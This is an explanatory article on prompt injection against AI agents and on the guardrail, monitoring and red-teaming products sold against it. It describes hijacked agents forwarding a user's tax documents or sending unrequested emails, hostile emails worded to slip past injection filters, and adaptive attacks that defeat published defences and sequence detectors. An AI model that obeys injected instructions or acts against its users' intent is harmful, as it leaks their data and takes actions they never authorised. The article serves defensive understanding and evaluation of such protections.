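# Runtime Guardrails and Automated Red Teaming of AI Agents: Why Agent Security Remains Unsolved

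## What AI agents are and why they can be hijacked

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as email, a web browser or a program that runs code. Agents act with their users' accounts and permissions, and much of what they read comes from strangers. A stranger can therefore write text that makes the model follow the stranger's instructions instead of the user's, which is called prompt injection. A young industry sells two kinds of protection against it. Runtime guardrails check what an agent reads and does during use, and automated red teaming attacks an agent first so that its makers can fix it before anyone else attacks.

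### The agent loop

The model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it, often called a harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request and standing instructions into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command or sending a message. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a final reply.

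Anthropic documents the same loop for its own agent, Claude Code. A quick question takes two or three passes through the loop, and a complicated job can take dozens of tool calls. The instructions, the conversation, the tool calls and their results accumulate in one context window, the text the model can process at once. When the window fills, the software replaces the older part with a summary.

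OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a user's unread email. The model issues a tool call for the messages, and the harness fetches them and adds their text to the prompt. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The model must then choose its next step from a prompt that contains both the user's request and the stranger's. If it treats the stranger's instruction as part of its task, it will call tools to search the mailbox and then send an email with an attachment. Both calls are well formed and come from the right agent, logged in to the right account. In *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025), MIT computer scientist Srini Devadas says that when attackers trick the assistant,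 "it is as if you were tricked".

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The email case is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker places hostile text in content that the agent reads while working, without ever having to interact with the agent directly. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

In a direct prompt injection, the hostile text arrives in the user's own message. Suppose the owner of the mailbox pastes in a "productivity prompt" from a forum without noticing that it contains an instruction to send copies of the mail elsewhere. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, consider indirect injection the harder case for agents with tools. They also warn that defences that track where text came from nearly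 always trust whatever the user enters, which is a mistake when someone has tricked the user into pasting hostile text.

A jailbreak needs no third party. For example, the mailbox's owner might ask the model to write a phishing email and, when its training makes it refuse, argue with it until it complies. The user is the attacker, trying to get around rules set by the model's maker. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complained in a post that people kept using the term for jailbreaks (Willison, 2024). By his definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined untrusted text to trusted text.

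A filter trained to spot dangerous subjects may do well against jailbreaks but still miss the stranger's email, because forwarding a tax return is a routine task.

### One stream of text

Developers try to tell the model which text to obey. Bolin explains that in OpenAI's interface, each item of the initial prompt has a role that sets how much weight its content should have. The system role carries the most weight, followed by developer, user and assistant. But the labels and the text they mark reach the model together, as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words that models process). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes without a surname, writes that data and instructions do not exist as separate things inside the model and "there is only ever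 'next token'". The model continues the text in the likeliest way. Training can make the continuation more likely to serve the user, but does not guarantee it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking largely by how a text sounds, even when its label contradicts this.

Security engineers have dealt with a similar mix-up before, most famously in SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program inserts a visitor's input, such as a name typed into a form, directly into the text of a command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then change what the command does, and so read or delete the whole database. The solution was the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a placeholder, and the database fixes the command's structure before the input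 is filled in. The database then treats any input as a value, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

Narisetty and colleagues compare this with other attacks in the same family and conclude that "detection lost and structure won". Engineers countered buffer overflows, in which input spills into memory that controls the program, with memory that cannot run data as code. They countered cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that a visitor submitted as text, by encoding that text before displaying it.

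In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) gave prompt injection its name and wished for a model that would take instructions and data as two separate inputs. A reader replied that OpenAI already offered one, but that it still followed instructions placed in the data. By April 2023, Willison had added a note calling this separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, with language models as they were then designed.

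A database can tell a command from a value because SQL has a grammar, which a parser uses to separate the two before anything runs. Natural language has nothing equivalent. The same words, "Please send the figures to Anna", are an instruction when the user types them and data when they appear in a message the user wants summarised. A developer can't simply forbid the agent to act on anything it reads in an email, because users will ask it to do what Anna wants in her last message, and handling such requests is much of what makes an agent useful.

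David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection was, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. On this view, developers should limit the damage and accept that some risk remains, or avoid language models where they cannot accept that risk. The argument seems to me to establish only that there is no guarantee against prompt injection.

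AI agents receive instructions and untrusted content in the same language, so there is no guarantee that they will distinguish them. This does not settle how often attacks succeed. People also receive instructions and junk mail in the same language, and they mostly keep the two apart. OpenAI relies on this similarity when it compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. The Decoder called the comparison misleading, arguing that the flaw is technical rather than human.

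### From a translation trick to agents with tools

Prompt injection began as a curiosity. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would obey a sentence it was supposed to translate into French. Willison named the attack in a post a day later. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon had it making absurd threats. The bot could only reply to posts, so the worst outcome was embarrassment. Willison (2022) was already uneasy, observing in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that engineers knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection.

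Hijacking a model became more dangerous once models could use tools. Willison reported that in October 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to hijack a demonstration version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. By August 2025, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier, there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

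The attacks changed as the models improved. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that a bare command planted in a Wikipedia article could once hijack an agent. The most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, with a plausible sender, a business reason and a claim that someone has already approved the request. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026). A month later, Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in different ways within ten days, and traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

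### Guardrails, safety training and sandboxes

A runtime guardrail is a check outside the agent's model that inspects the model's inputs, tool calls or outputs during use and can allow them, block them or escalate them, usually to a person. In the email example, a guardrail could flag the stranger's message before the model reads it, or stop the outgoing email because the address is unfamiliar. If the address belongs to the user's accountant, the block is a false alarm. Some guardrails are AI models that assess this content, while others, called policy monitors, apply fixed rules to tool calls regardless of the agent's reasoning.

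Anthropic's documentation describes how developers can add such a check with a "hook", their own code that runs after the model requests a tool call and before the harness carries it out. If the hook rejects the call, the harness doesn't carry it out, and the model receives a message about the rejection. The hook runs in the developer's application, outside the context window that contains the stranger's text.

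In safety training, the developer trains the model on examples of attacks until it tends to ignore them. In the email example, the model would read the stranger's instruction and carry on summarising. If the training fails on a particular message, nothing in the model stops the tool call, which is the reason to add a separate guardrail. OpenAI says ChatGPT uses both. Training makes the agent refuse in most known attempts to steal information from a conversation. When it doesn't refuse, a separate check detects that the information is about to be sent to a third party and either asks the user or blocks the transfer.

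A sandbox limits which files and network connections a program can reach, but it does not check whether an action makes sense. It can keep a hijacked coding agent away from the rest of the computer, though it does little to protect a mailbox if the agent needs to both read and send mail. A sandbox may also not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools that users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

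Automated red teaming uses software, usually another AI model, to search for inputs that make an agent fail, mostly before an attack happens, so that the agent's makers can fix it. For instance, OpenAI's automated attacker found an email that made an agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Testers try to imitate an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, sees how it responds and adjusts. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate means little unless readers also know how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

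### What "unsolved" can mean

In October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, listed its protections in a post on X but conceded that "prompt injection remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". The admission, which Nolan reported, is useful to critics of agents because it came from a company that sells one. "Unsolved" can mean that no guarantee exists, that the measured failure rate is too high for the stakes, or that nobody can verify the rate. Evidence about one of these claims often doesn't settle the others.

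The least disputed claim is that no defence guarantees protection against prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". Narisetty and colleagues distinguish the lack of a guarantee from the claim that defences inside the model always fail, which they reject. A 2026 contest illustrates the difference between resisting many attacks and guaranteeing security. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it leak a secret, and about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison found the result surprising but still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below roughly one in 2,000, with 95% confidence. That estimate applies only to attackers like those who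 took part, while a guarantee would have to cover all attackers.

Whether the failure rate is too high depends on what the agent can do. A rate of 2% may be tolerable for an agent that fills a shopping basket, but probably not for one that can move money. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, answered Stuckey that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining one percent. Attackers can also keep trying, since sending another email takes almost no effort. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached about 99% by the hundredth, so some scenarios were evidently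 much harder to attack than others. Newer models do better. On a different test, by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder.

Verification is the hardest of the three to improve by building a better model. A test with a fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and an adaptive attacker will try others. Narisetty and colleagues describe how researchers adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. Most of these defences had reported attack success near zero, but the adapted attacks raised it above 90% for most of the twelve. The developers of the strongest agents also publish many of the most favourable figures, or pay for the tests behind them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a commissioned evaluation had found no successful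 injections against its newest models in Claude Code's automatic mode. Willison hoped this was true and asked for more independent confirmation.

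## The companies and open projects building agent protection

Most companies that use AI agents run them on a model that someone else trained. They can't retrain the model when an attack succeeds, but they can add protective software around the agent or pay someone to test it with attacks beforehand. Agent Security Index, an online directory of products for both purposes, listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026. Of these, 23 monitor agents while they run, 17 filter text, 17 control or check the tools an agent uses, 16 carry out red teaming, 16 manage agents' identities and permissions, and 13 keep records for debugging and audits.

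### What the products do

A text filter reads what goes into a model and what comes out, and flags or blocks anything that resembles an attack or a leak. Check Point, an Israeli security company, sells one it acquired with the startup Lakera. The filter screens prompts, tool calls, tool results and tool descriptions, since an attacker can hide instructions in the descriptions too. When it announced the purchase, Check Point (2025) claimed detection rates above 98%, false alarms below 0.5% and a delay of less than 50 milliseconds. It did not say which attacks it had tested, and a detection rate means little without that information. Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer similar filters within their cloud services.

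Gateways check tool calls instead of text. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The programs that offer the tools are called MCP servers, and a gateway sits between them and the agent, where it can block a call before the server receives it. One open-source example is aggrete, which is listed in Prompt Security's continually updated directory, *AI Security Startups Map* (2025). It applies the customer's written rules to every tool call and keeps a record of earlier calls, so a rule can stop an agent from sending anything out after it has read untrusted content. In the earlier email example, that rule would have kept the tax documents in the mailbox however persuasive the stranger's message was, but it would also have stopped the agent from replying to honest strangers.

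Vendors of gateways and scanners argue that MCP servers themselves are unsafe. Enkrypt AI, a startup that tests models and agents, scanned 25,000 MCP servers in two months and found vulnerabilities in 73% of them, according to Anaconda (2026). Anaconda, a software company, bought Enkrypt AI and now sells protection against such flaws. It did not say how serious the flaws were or how many an attacker could use.

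A large company may not know what agents it has, and runtime monitoring platforms start from this more basic problem. Zenity's platform lists a company's agents and the tools and data each can reach. Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, gives the example of an agent that can modify a database it only needs to read. Administrators describe forbidden behaviour in ordinary language, and an AI assistant turns the description into rules. The platform checks each action against the rules, and if an action breaks them, it blocks the action or shuts down the agent. Much of the protection therefore depends on whether the assistant translates the description correctly.

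Two newer products decide what to block in different ways. Arcjet's product lets a company set fixed limits, such as the largest refund an agent may issue, and checks them before the action goes through. Riley (2026) reports in *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production* that the customer's application can then stop the call, ask a person or send the agent an explanation. Rein Security's product learns what is normal for each agent, as Wheatley (2026) describes in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*. A learned baseline can catch actions that nobody thought to forbid, which fixed limits miss, but an agent with a legitimate new task will also look abnormal.

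Red-teaming products attack the agent and report what worked. Dreadnode simulates attacks using, by its own count, more than 100 tactics, examines the MCP servers an agent uses and ranks the faults by severity, according to Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*. Trent AI, a London startup, uses separate groups of agents to find weaknesses, rank them, propose fixes and track how the application's security changes. Noma Security published a testing engine in November that checks what an agent did as well as what it said, which is sensible when the damage comes from tool calls.

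Identity products give an agent its own account with limited permissions, instead of an employee's. Each time an agent requests access, Aembit's system checks both the agent and the person operating it, then issues a short-lived credential. An agent that summarises email could get permission to read messages but not to send them. As with a sandbox, this helps little if the task requires both reading and sending. AariaSec, another entry on Prompt Security's map, markets its product as addressing this gap by looking for agents that depart from their usual behaviour.

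### Why one directory lists 102 tools and another 457 vendors

Prompt Security's map listed 457 vendors in October 2026, more than four times the number of tools in Agent Security Index a month later. The map counts companies, while the index counts products, including free projects with no company behind them. The map also has 14 categories to the index's six, with separate ones for browser security, data governance and the security of AI-written code.

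The map's entry rules are also applied loosely. Prompt Security's *About this Map & Methodology* requires a product whose primary purpose is securing AI, yet the map includes AccuKnox, whose entry describes its AI features as an addition to a cloud-security platform. The map also lists AariaSec, which has no revenue and three pilot customers. The index's total of 102 tools is inflated too. It includes LLM Guard, an open-source filter whose maintainers stopped work in July 2026, and Vigil, whose code has not changed since January 2024.

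Neither total shows how many working alternatives a buyer has. The same company can count under several headings on the map. In June, the map had 294 vendors, but its three largest categories alone had 403 entries. Prompt Security itself sells guardrails and red teaming, and CRN's *SentinelOne To Acquire AI Protection Startup Prompt Security* reported its sale to the security company SentinelOne. A large and growing field helps a vendor persuade customers that they need this kind of product, even though a long list also shows them its rivals.

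The map grew by 163 vendors between June and October. Some of those companies were new, and others may have existed for years before the curators found them. But of the 294 vendors listed in June, 177 (60%) were founded between 2023 and 2025, with a peak of 61 in 2024. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), from the trade magazine CRN, includes no company founded before 2020.

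### Money for young companies

By June 2026, 214 of the vendors on Prompt Security's map had disclosed a combined $7.5 billion in funding. Some of that money funded work other than protecting agents, because the map includes older companies such as ActiveFence, which began in 2018 and worked against harmful online content before turning to AI security.

AIR (2026) announced $50 million in funding on 1 September, led by Sequoia Capital and Greenoaks. Its software inspects the add-ons, tools and data that an agent picks up before the agent acts on them. The founders started the company that same year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026). AIR based its case to investors and customers partly on its own research, in which it found more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from untrusted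 outside sources. The number of installations indicates how many agents an attacker might reach through such a source, but AIR did not report how many attackers had done so.

A day later HiddenLayer (2026) announced $100 million in funding for a platform that covers simulated attacks and runtime protection. Its previous round, in 2023, was half that size. HiddenLayer said its annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year and that it had signed over 50 new customers. It did not publish the revenue figure, so the growth could have started from a small base. Rein Security raised $25 million in October, bringing its total to $35 million. Trent AI, which three former Amazon Web Services engineers founded in 2025, began selling in April 2026 with $13 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding* (2026).

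These sums are good evidence that investors expect companies to pay for agent security, but weak evidence that the products work, because investors can profit when a larger company buys a startup before anyone has thoroughly tested its product. A sale can come within months of a funding round. Zenity (2026) announced a $125 million round on 3 August, and on 3 December the network and security company F5 said it would buy Zenity for about $700 million. According to Deutscher, that was $200 million above Zenity's last valuation.

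### Who is buying them

Agent Security Index marks 28 of its 102 tools as acquired or parent-owned. Most of the buyers are established security companies that want to add agent protection to their existing products. Check Point did not disclose what it paid for Lakera, but CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gives an estimate in its title. The deals in the table with a known, reported or estimated price total about $1.5 billion.

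| Announced | Buyer | Company | Main product | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Text filter and red teaming | $300 million (estimate) | CTech |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Red teaming | Undisclosed | OpenAI (2026) |
| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Scanning and guardrails | Undisclosed | Anaconda |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | Monitoring and filtering; red teaming | $495 million (reported) | Deutscher |
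| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Runtime monitoring | About $700 million | Deutscher |

F5 alone has made three such purchases in about 15 months. Before Zenity, it bought CalypsoAI, whose filter it now sells as F5 AI Guardrails, and then SurePath AI, as Security World Market reported in *F5 acquires SurePath AI and launches AI Security Platform*. F5 said Zenity would let it handle several uses that its technology still didn't cover after those two purchases.

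The buyers are also merging. In November CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, another large security company, for $43.9 billion. Both sell agent monitoring, and Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026*, a comparison of 23 products, lists them as separate suppliers. The comparison, last updated on 17 November, still showed Zenity as having no new owner and was out of date within three weeks.

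An acquisition can help a startup's customers. A startup with a few dozen employees may struggle to support a bank, while a large security company can connect an agent monitor to the systems it already runs on the bank's computers. But customers who chose a specialist then depend on the buyer's plans. Anaconda promised that Enkrypt AI's existing products and support would not change, and also announced that the two companies were working towards a single platform.

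### When a model developer owns the testing tool

OpenAI's agreement to buy Promptfoo raises a different problem, because OpenAI makes some of the models that Promptfoo's users test. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024, and its free software generates attacks on an AI application and reports which ones succeed. Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* says that more than 350,000 developers have used the software, although the company had only 23 employees. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites a 2025 valuation of $86 million.

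OpenAI plans to build the software into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run agents, so that customers can find weaknesses during development. The founders expect to gain access to research on the models themselves. A tester who can see how a model works inside may find faults that an outsider would miss, and a test that comes with the platform will reach developers who would never have bought one.

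But OpenAI would also decide which attacks the tool tries by default and how it scores the results, for both its own models and its competitors'. This could bias the results even if nobody acted dishonestly, because OpenAI's engineers know best the attacks they have already trained their models to resist. A test that relied heavily on those attacks would make OpenAI's models look more secure than they are.

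Webster and D'Angelo promise that Promptfoo will stay open source and keep supporting models from many providers. Open code is a meaningful safeguard because outsiders can read the tests, add their own and continue a separate version if OpenAI neglects the project. The promise has no end date, but no outside body enforces it, and it does not cover what OpenAI builds into Frontier.

OpenAI's ownership of the tool matters most when a test finds nothing, because a customer then needs to know which attacks the tool tried and who chose them. If the tool breaks an OpenAI agent, there is little reason to doubt the result, and the company can fix the fault. The purchase could therefore make agents on Frontier safer while making a clean test report less convincing to anyone outside OpenAI.

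Other vendors have looser ties to model developers. Microsoft's venture fund invested in HiddenLayer's latest round, and HiddenLayer says it helps protect the users of a leading model provider it does not name. Enkrypt AI is a compliance partner of OpenAI. A customer or investor has less influence than an owner, but a buyer who wants an independent tester should ask about a vendor's owners, investors and customers.

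### Open projects

Forty-two of the 102 tools in Agent Security Index are open source. They include NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding programmable checks to AI applications, and PurpleLlama, a set of filters and testing tools from Meta. Among the red-teaming kits here with public usage figures, Promptfoo's free version is the most widely used, with 130,000 developers using it each month when OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo.

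NVIDIA's OpenShell protects the computer around the agent. According to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*, OpenShell runs each agent in its own sandbox, and a written policy controls which files, network connections and credentials the agent can use. The agent never receives the real passwords or keys, so a hijacked agent cannot leak them. The project is changing quickly. Its gateways could start without authentication until version 0.1.6, from late October 2026. A week later, version 0.1.7 changed the log format, which breaks older log-reading software.

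Cisco released Project Quarry on 28 October. It has a language for writing rules about sequences of agent actions and an engine that searches the records of an agent's work for matches. This addresses a weakness of checks that look at one action at a time. As David Mytton, Arcjet's chief executive, told Riley, actions that "look perfectly reasonable on their own" can add up to something dangerous. For example, reading a customer list and sending an email are both ordinary, but the first followed by the second may be a theft. Cisco says it already uses Quarry in AI Defense, its commercial product.

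Publishing a filter's code lets outsiders check it for mistakes, which they can't do with most commercial filters. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will maintain the filter, as LLM Guard's users found out in July. An abandoned filter still runs, but its developers no longer update it to detect new attacks.

### A shared list of risks

Vendors and buyers have at least some common vocabulary. On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it says hundreds of experts contributed to. The list begins with "Agent Goal Hijack", in which malicious content redirects an agent from its task, as in the case of the stranger's email. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a summary for the financial industry, also lists supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of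 people's trust in agents.

The range of entries helps explain why no single type of product is enough. A text filter may catch a hostile email but does little to check whether two agents have verified each other's identity. A gateway can block an unapproved tool, though it can't stop a person from trusting an agent's bad advice. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* stresses that OWASP drew on real incidents, which makes the list a reasonable starting point for a buyer's questions. However, a vendor that claims to cover all ten risks may protect poorly against some of them.

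### What a buyer has to sort out

Although the risks have shared names, vendors use the same names for different products. Akamai's "Firewall for AI" filters text. AIR's "firewall" vets add-ons and screens what enters an agent's context, while Operant AI sells a "semantic firewall" that tries to judge intent. Descriptions of a single feature can differ too. Deutscher describes CrowdStrike's new AI Kill Switch as a way to shut down an agent and keep it from restarting, whereas Agent Security Index says it cuts off access to chosen AI models. It may do both, but a company planning to rely on it in an emergency would want to know exactly what it shuts off.

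Comparing products is harder still because so many overlap. Agent Security Index lists six suites that each combine discovery, red teaming and runtime protection. More than half of the 23 platforms in its comparison have no published price. Independent test results would help, but the index still marks its entries "Lab: pending", and in June AMTSO (2026), an industry body for security testing, had only a draft of its guidelines for testing such products. Justin Tibbs of Presidio, a technology reseller, told CRN that his company was trying to work out which startups it could rely on. By early December, two of the ten startups on CRN's midyear list, Zenity and Pillar Security, had agreed to be acquired.

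Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, compares the agent security market with the early market for fraud detection, in which vendors sold separate tools until buyers wanted one system to combine their signals and decide on each payment. In Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, Care expects the lasting products to be those that decide at runtime what an agent may do and for whom. He thinks standalone detection of prompt injection is "on borrowed time", because gateways and model developers will absorb it. F5's purchase of Zenity fits his forecast about runtime products only loosely, because Zenity makes the runtime decisions Care favours but is still being absorbed by a larger platform. If he is right about prompt injection detection, companies will increasingly get their injection filters from the developers of the models those filters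 are supposed to protect.

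## The case for checking an agent's inputs and actions as it runs

The newest models ignore most instructions from strangers, but supporters of runtime guardrails argue that an agent with access to email or money still needs a second line of defence.

Companies can also add their own checks to an agent they did not build. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the payroll software company Gusto routes Claude Code's tool traffic through its own proxy, which inspects prompts and limits the tools before Anthropic's checks apply.

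Without an automated check, a person often has to approve each risky action, and people soon stop reading the requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests in a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Claude Code's automated check stopped 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so the gap may be smaller among users who are and would bear the damage themselves.

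A second check can catch attacks that the first one misses. If the first misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those, only 1% get through. This works only if the checks tend to miss different attacks, and one way to encourage that is to place them where they receive different information.

### Where a guardrail can look

In the email example, a user asks an agent to summarise unread mail, and a stranger's message tells it to forward the user's tax documents. A guardrail can first check the user's request for a jailbreak, or for hostile text that the user has pasted in by mistake. This check will miss the attack in the example, because the request for a summary is harmless and the agent has not yet read the stranger's message.

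A good time to record what a task requires is before the agent reads anything from outside. At that point, ClawGuard, a research system (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), has the agent's model list the files, websites and commands it will need. The user can correct the list before the work begins. For the email task, the list should include reading mail but not sending it. A vaguer request, such as "deal with my inbox", would give the model much less information for making the list.

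The next chance to check comes when the harness fetches the mail, because a guardrail can read the stranger's whole message before the model does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail that adds a warning to suspicious text and then passes it on. In Google's Chrome browser, a classifier checks each page while the agent plans its next step, and Chrome blocks actions based on content that the classifier flags as hostile. Parker (2025) concedes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the classifier cannot flag everything that might influence the model.

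A malicious message that reads like ordinary business is hard for an input check to catch. *AI Agent Security in 2026*, an engineer's guide, recounts an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in June 2025. The hostile email was worded as if for its human recipient, and it got past Microsoft's injection filter. An input check also cannot tell whether the agent will obey a message, so it may raise an alarm over text that the model would have ignored.

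If the model follows the stranger's instructions, it will request a search for tax documents and then an email to an outside address with the documents attached. A guardrail can compare each of these tool calls with what the user asked for. Anthropic gives the judge, the model that makes this comparison, only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Leaving out the tool results keeps the stranger's message from reaching the judge directly, and leaving out the agent's explanations keeps a hijacked agent's justifications from influencing the decision. Sending tax documents to a stranger has nothing to do with summarising mail, and the judge can detect that mismatch without seeing the message that caused it.

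The drawback is that the judge lacks context. If the user had asked the agent to handle anything urgent, the judge could not open the message to find out who wanted the documents. Chrome's equivalent receives only a description of the proposed action. Parker defends this by saying the model "has less context, but it also has a simpler job".

In Codex, some tool calls never reach a judge because OpenAI's Auto-review examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 720 went to review and 7 were refused. An agent could still damage files that the sandbox allows it to change.

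A guardrail can also inspect what leaves the system. ClawGuard searches outgoing tool calls for patterns such as access keys and redacts them. With a suitable pattern, it could remove a tax number from the text of the stranger's email, but a scanned tax return contains no text to match. The agent's final reply needs checking too, because in the Copilot attack the data left through the reply. A reply can also do harm without leaking anything. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, six attacks from one test set got past ClawGuard, and all six made the agent slant a document or an assessment. These attacks produced no suspicious tool call, and their instructions were similar to ones a company's style guide could contain.

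Finally, a guardrail can examine the whole record of steps. By now the record shows that the agent read a message from an unknown sender, searched for tax documents and emailed them to a new address, which looks like theft. *TrajAD* (2026) recommends checking the whole record for agents' mistakes in general, because tools that check only single calls or the final answer can miss a fault in the steps leading to that answer. It proposes halting the agent when a detector finds a fault and returning it to the step before the fault. That could undo an edit but not a sent email. A detector that reads only finished sessions would find the theft after the documents had been sent.

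### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a classifier trained on many attacks and many harmless texts. It gives each new text a score, and the guardrail flags any text whose score reaches a threshold. Classifiers are fast and need little compute, but they learn from earlier attacks, so attackers may evade them with new wording.

A model judge is a second language model that uses a written policy to reason about a case. It can consider what the user meant as well as how a text sounds. Meta's AlignmentCheck, for example, uses a model to read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then decide whether the latest step serves some aim other than the user's. This takes longer because the judge has to read and reason about each step.

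*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of defense on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 882 attack cases with four fixed wordings and one attempt each. Without protection, attackers succeeded 16.9% of the time on average. A classifier called PromptGuard reduced this to 9.6%. Another classifier, PIGuard, reduced it to 0.9%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking fell from 58% to 35%. PromptArmor, which uses an ordinary language model to find and remove injected instructions, reduced successful attacks to 0.5% with 54% of tasks completed, but nearly doubled the running time.

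Sequence detectors look for suspicious patterns in the record of an agent's tool calls. Some count which tools the agent used, while others are small neural networks that read the calls in order. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several of these detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial agent sessions. Given one hijacked and one harmless session from the collection, one of the neural networks gave the hijacked session the higher score 94% of the time. This fell to 67% when the researchers hid the tool names, where guessing would give 50%. A company that often connects new tools would face a similar problem.

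The detectors did no better than guessing on sessions from AgentDojo, a different benchmark. AlignmentCheck, which had not trained on either benchmark, ranked the AgentDojo pairs correctly 93% of the time. One explanation is that benchmarks make detection too easy. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector that reads the text could score almost perfectly by learning those phrases.

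Detectors trained on other AgentDojo tasks did much better on AgentDojo, which suggests that a company might succeed by training a detector on its own records. But it would need enough examples of hijacked sessions, and it may have few. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes other obstacles. One published detector needs labelled examples for each kind of task, another needs access to the model's internal workings, and a third raised false alarms 66.7% of the time on harmless data.

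### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives the stranger's email a score of 0.7, and gives 0.6 to a genuine message from the user's accountant asking for the same documents. A threshold of 0.65 blocks the stranger's email and lets the accountant's through. But a more polite attack might score 0.5, and a blunt request from an accountant might score 0.8. A threshold low enough to catch the polite attack would block both genuine requests, and one high enough to allow the blunt request would let both attacks through.

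The trade-off also applies to model judges. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3, an open model, with two standards of proof. It flagged 77% of hijacked AgentDrift sessions and 17% of harmless ones under the stricter standard, and 85% and 22% under the looser one.

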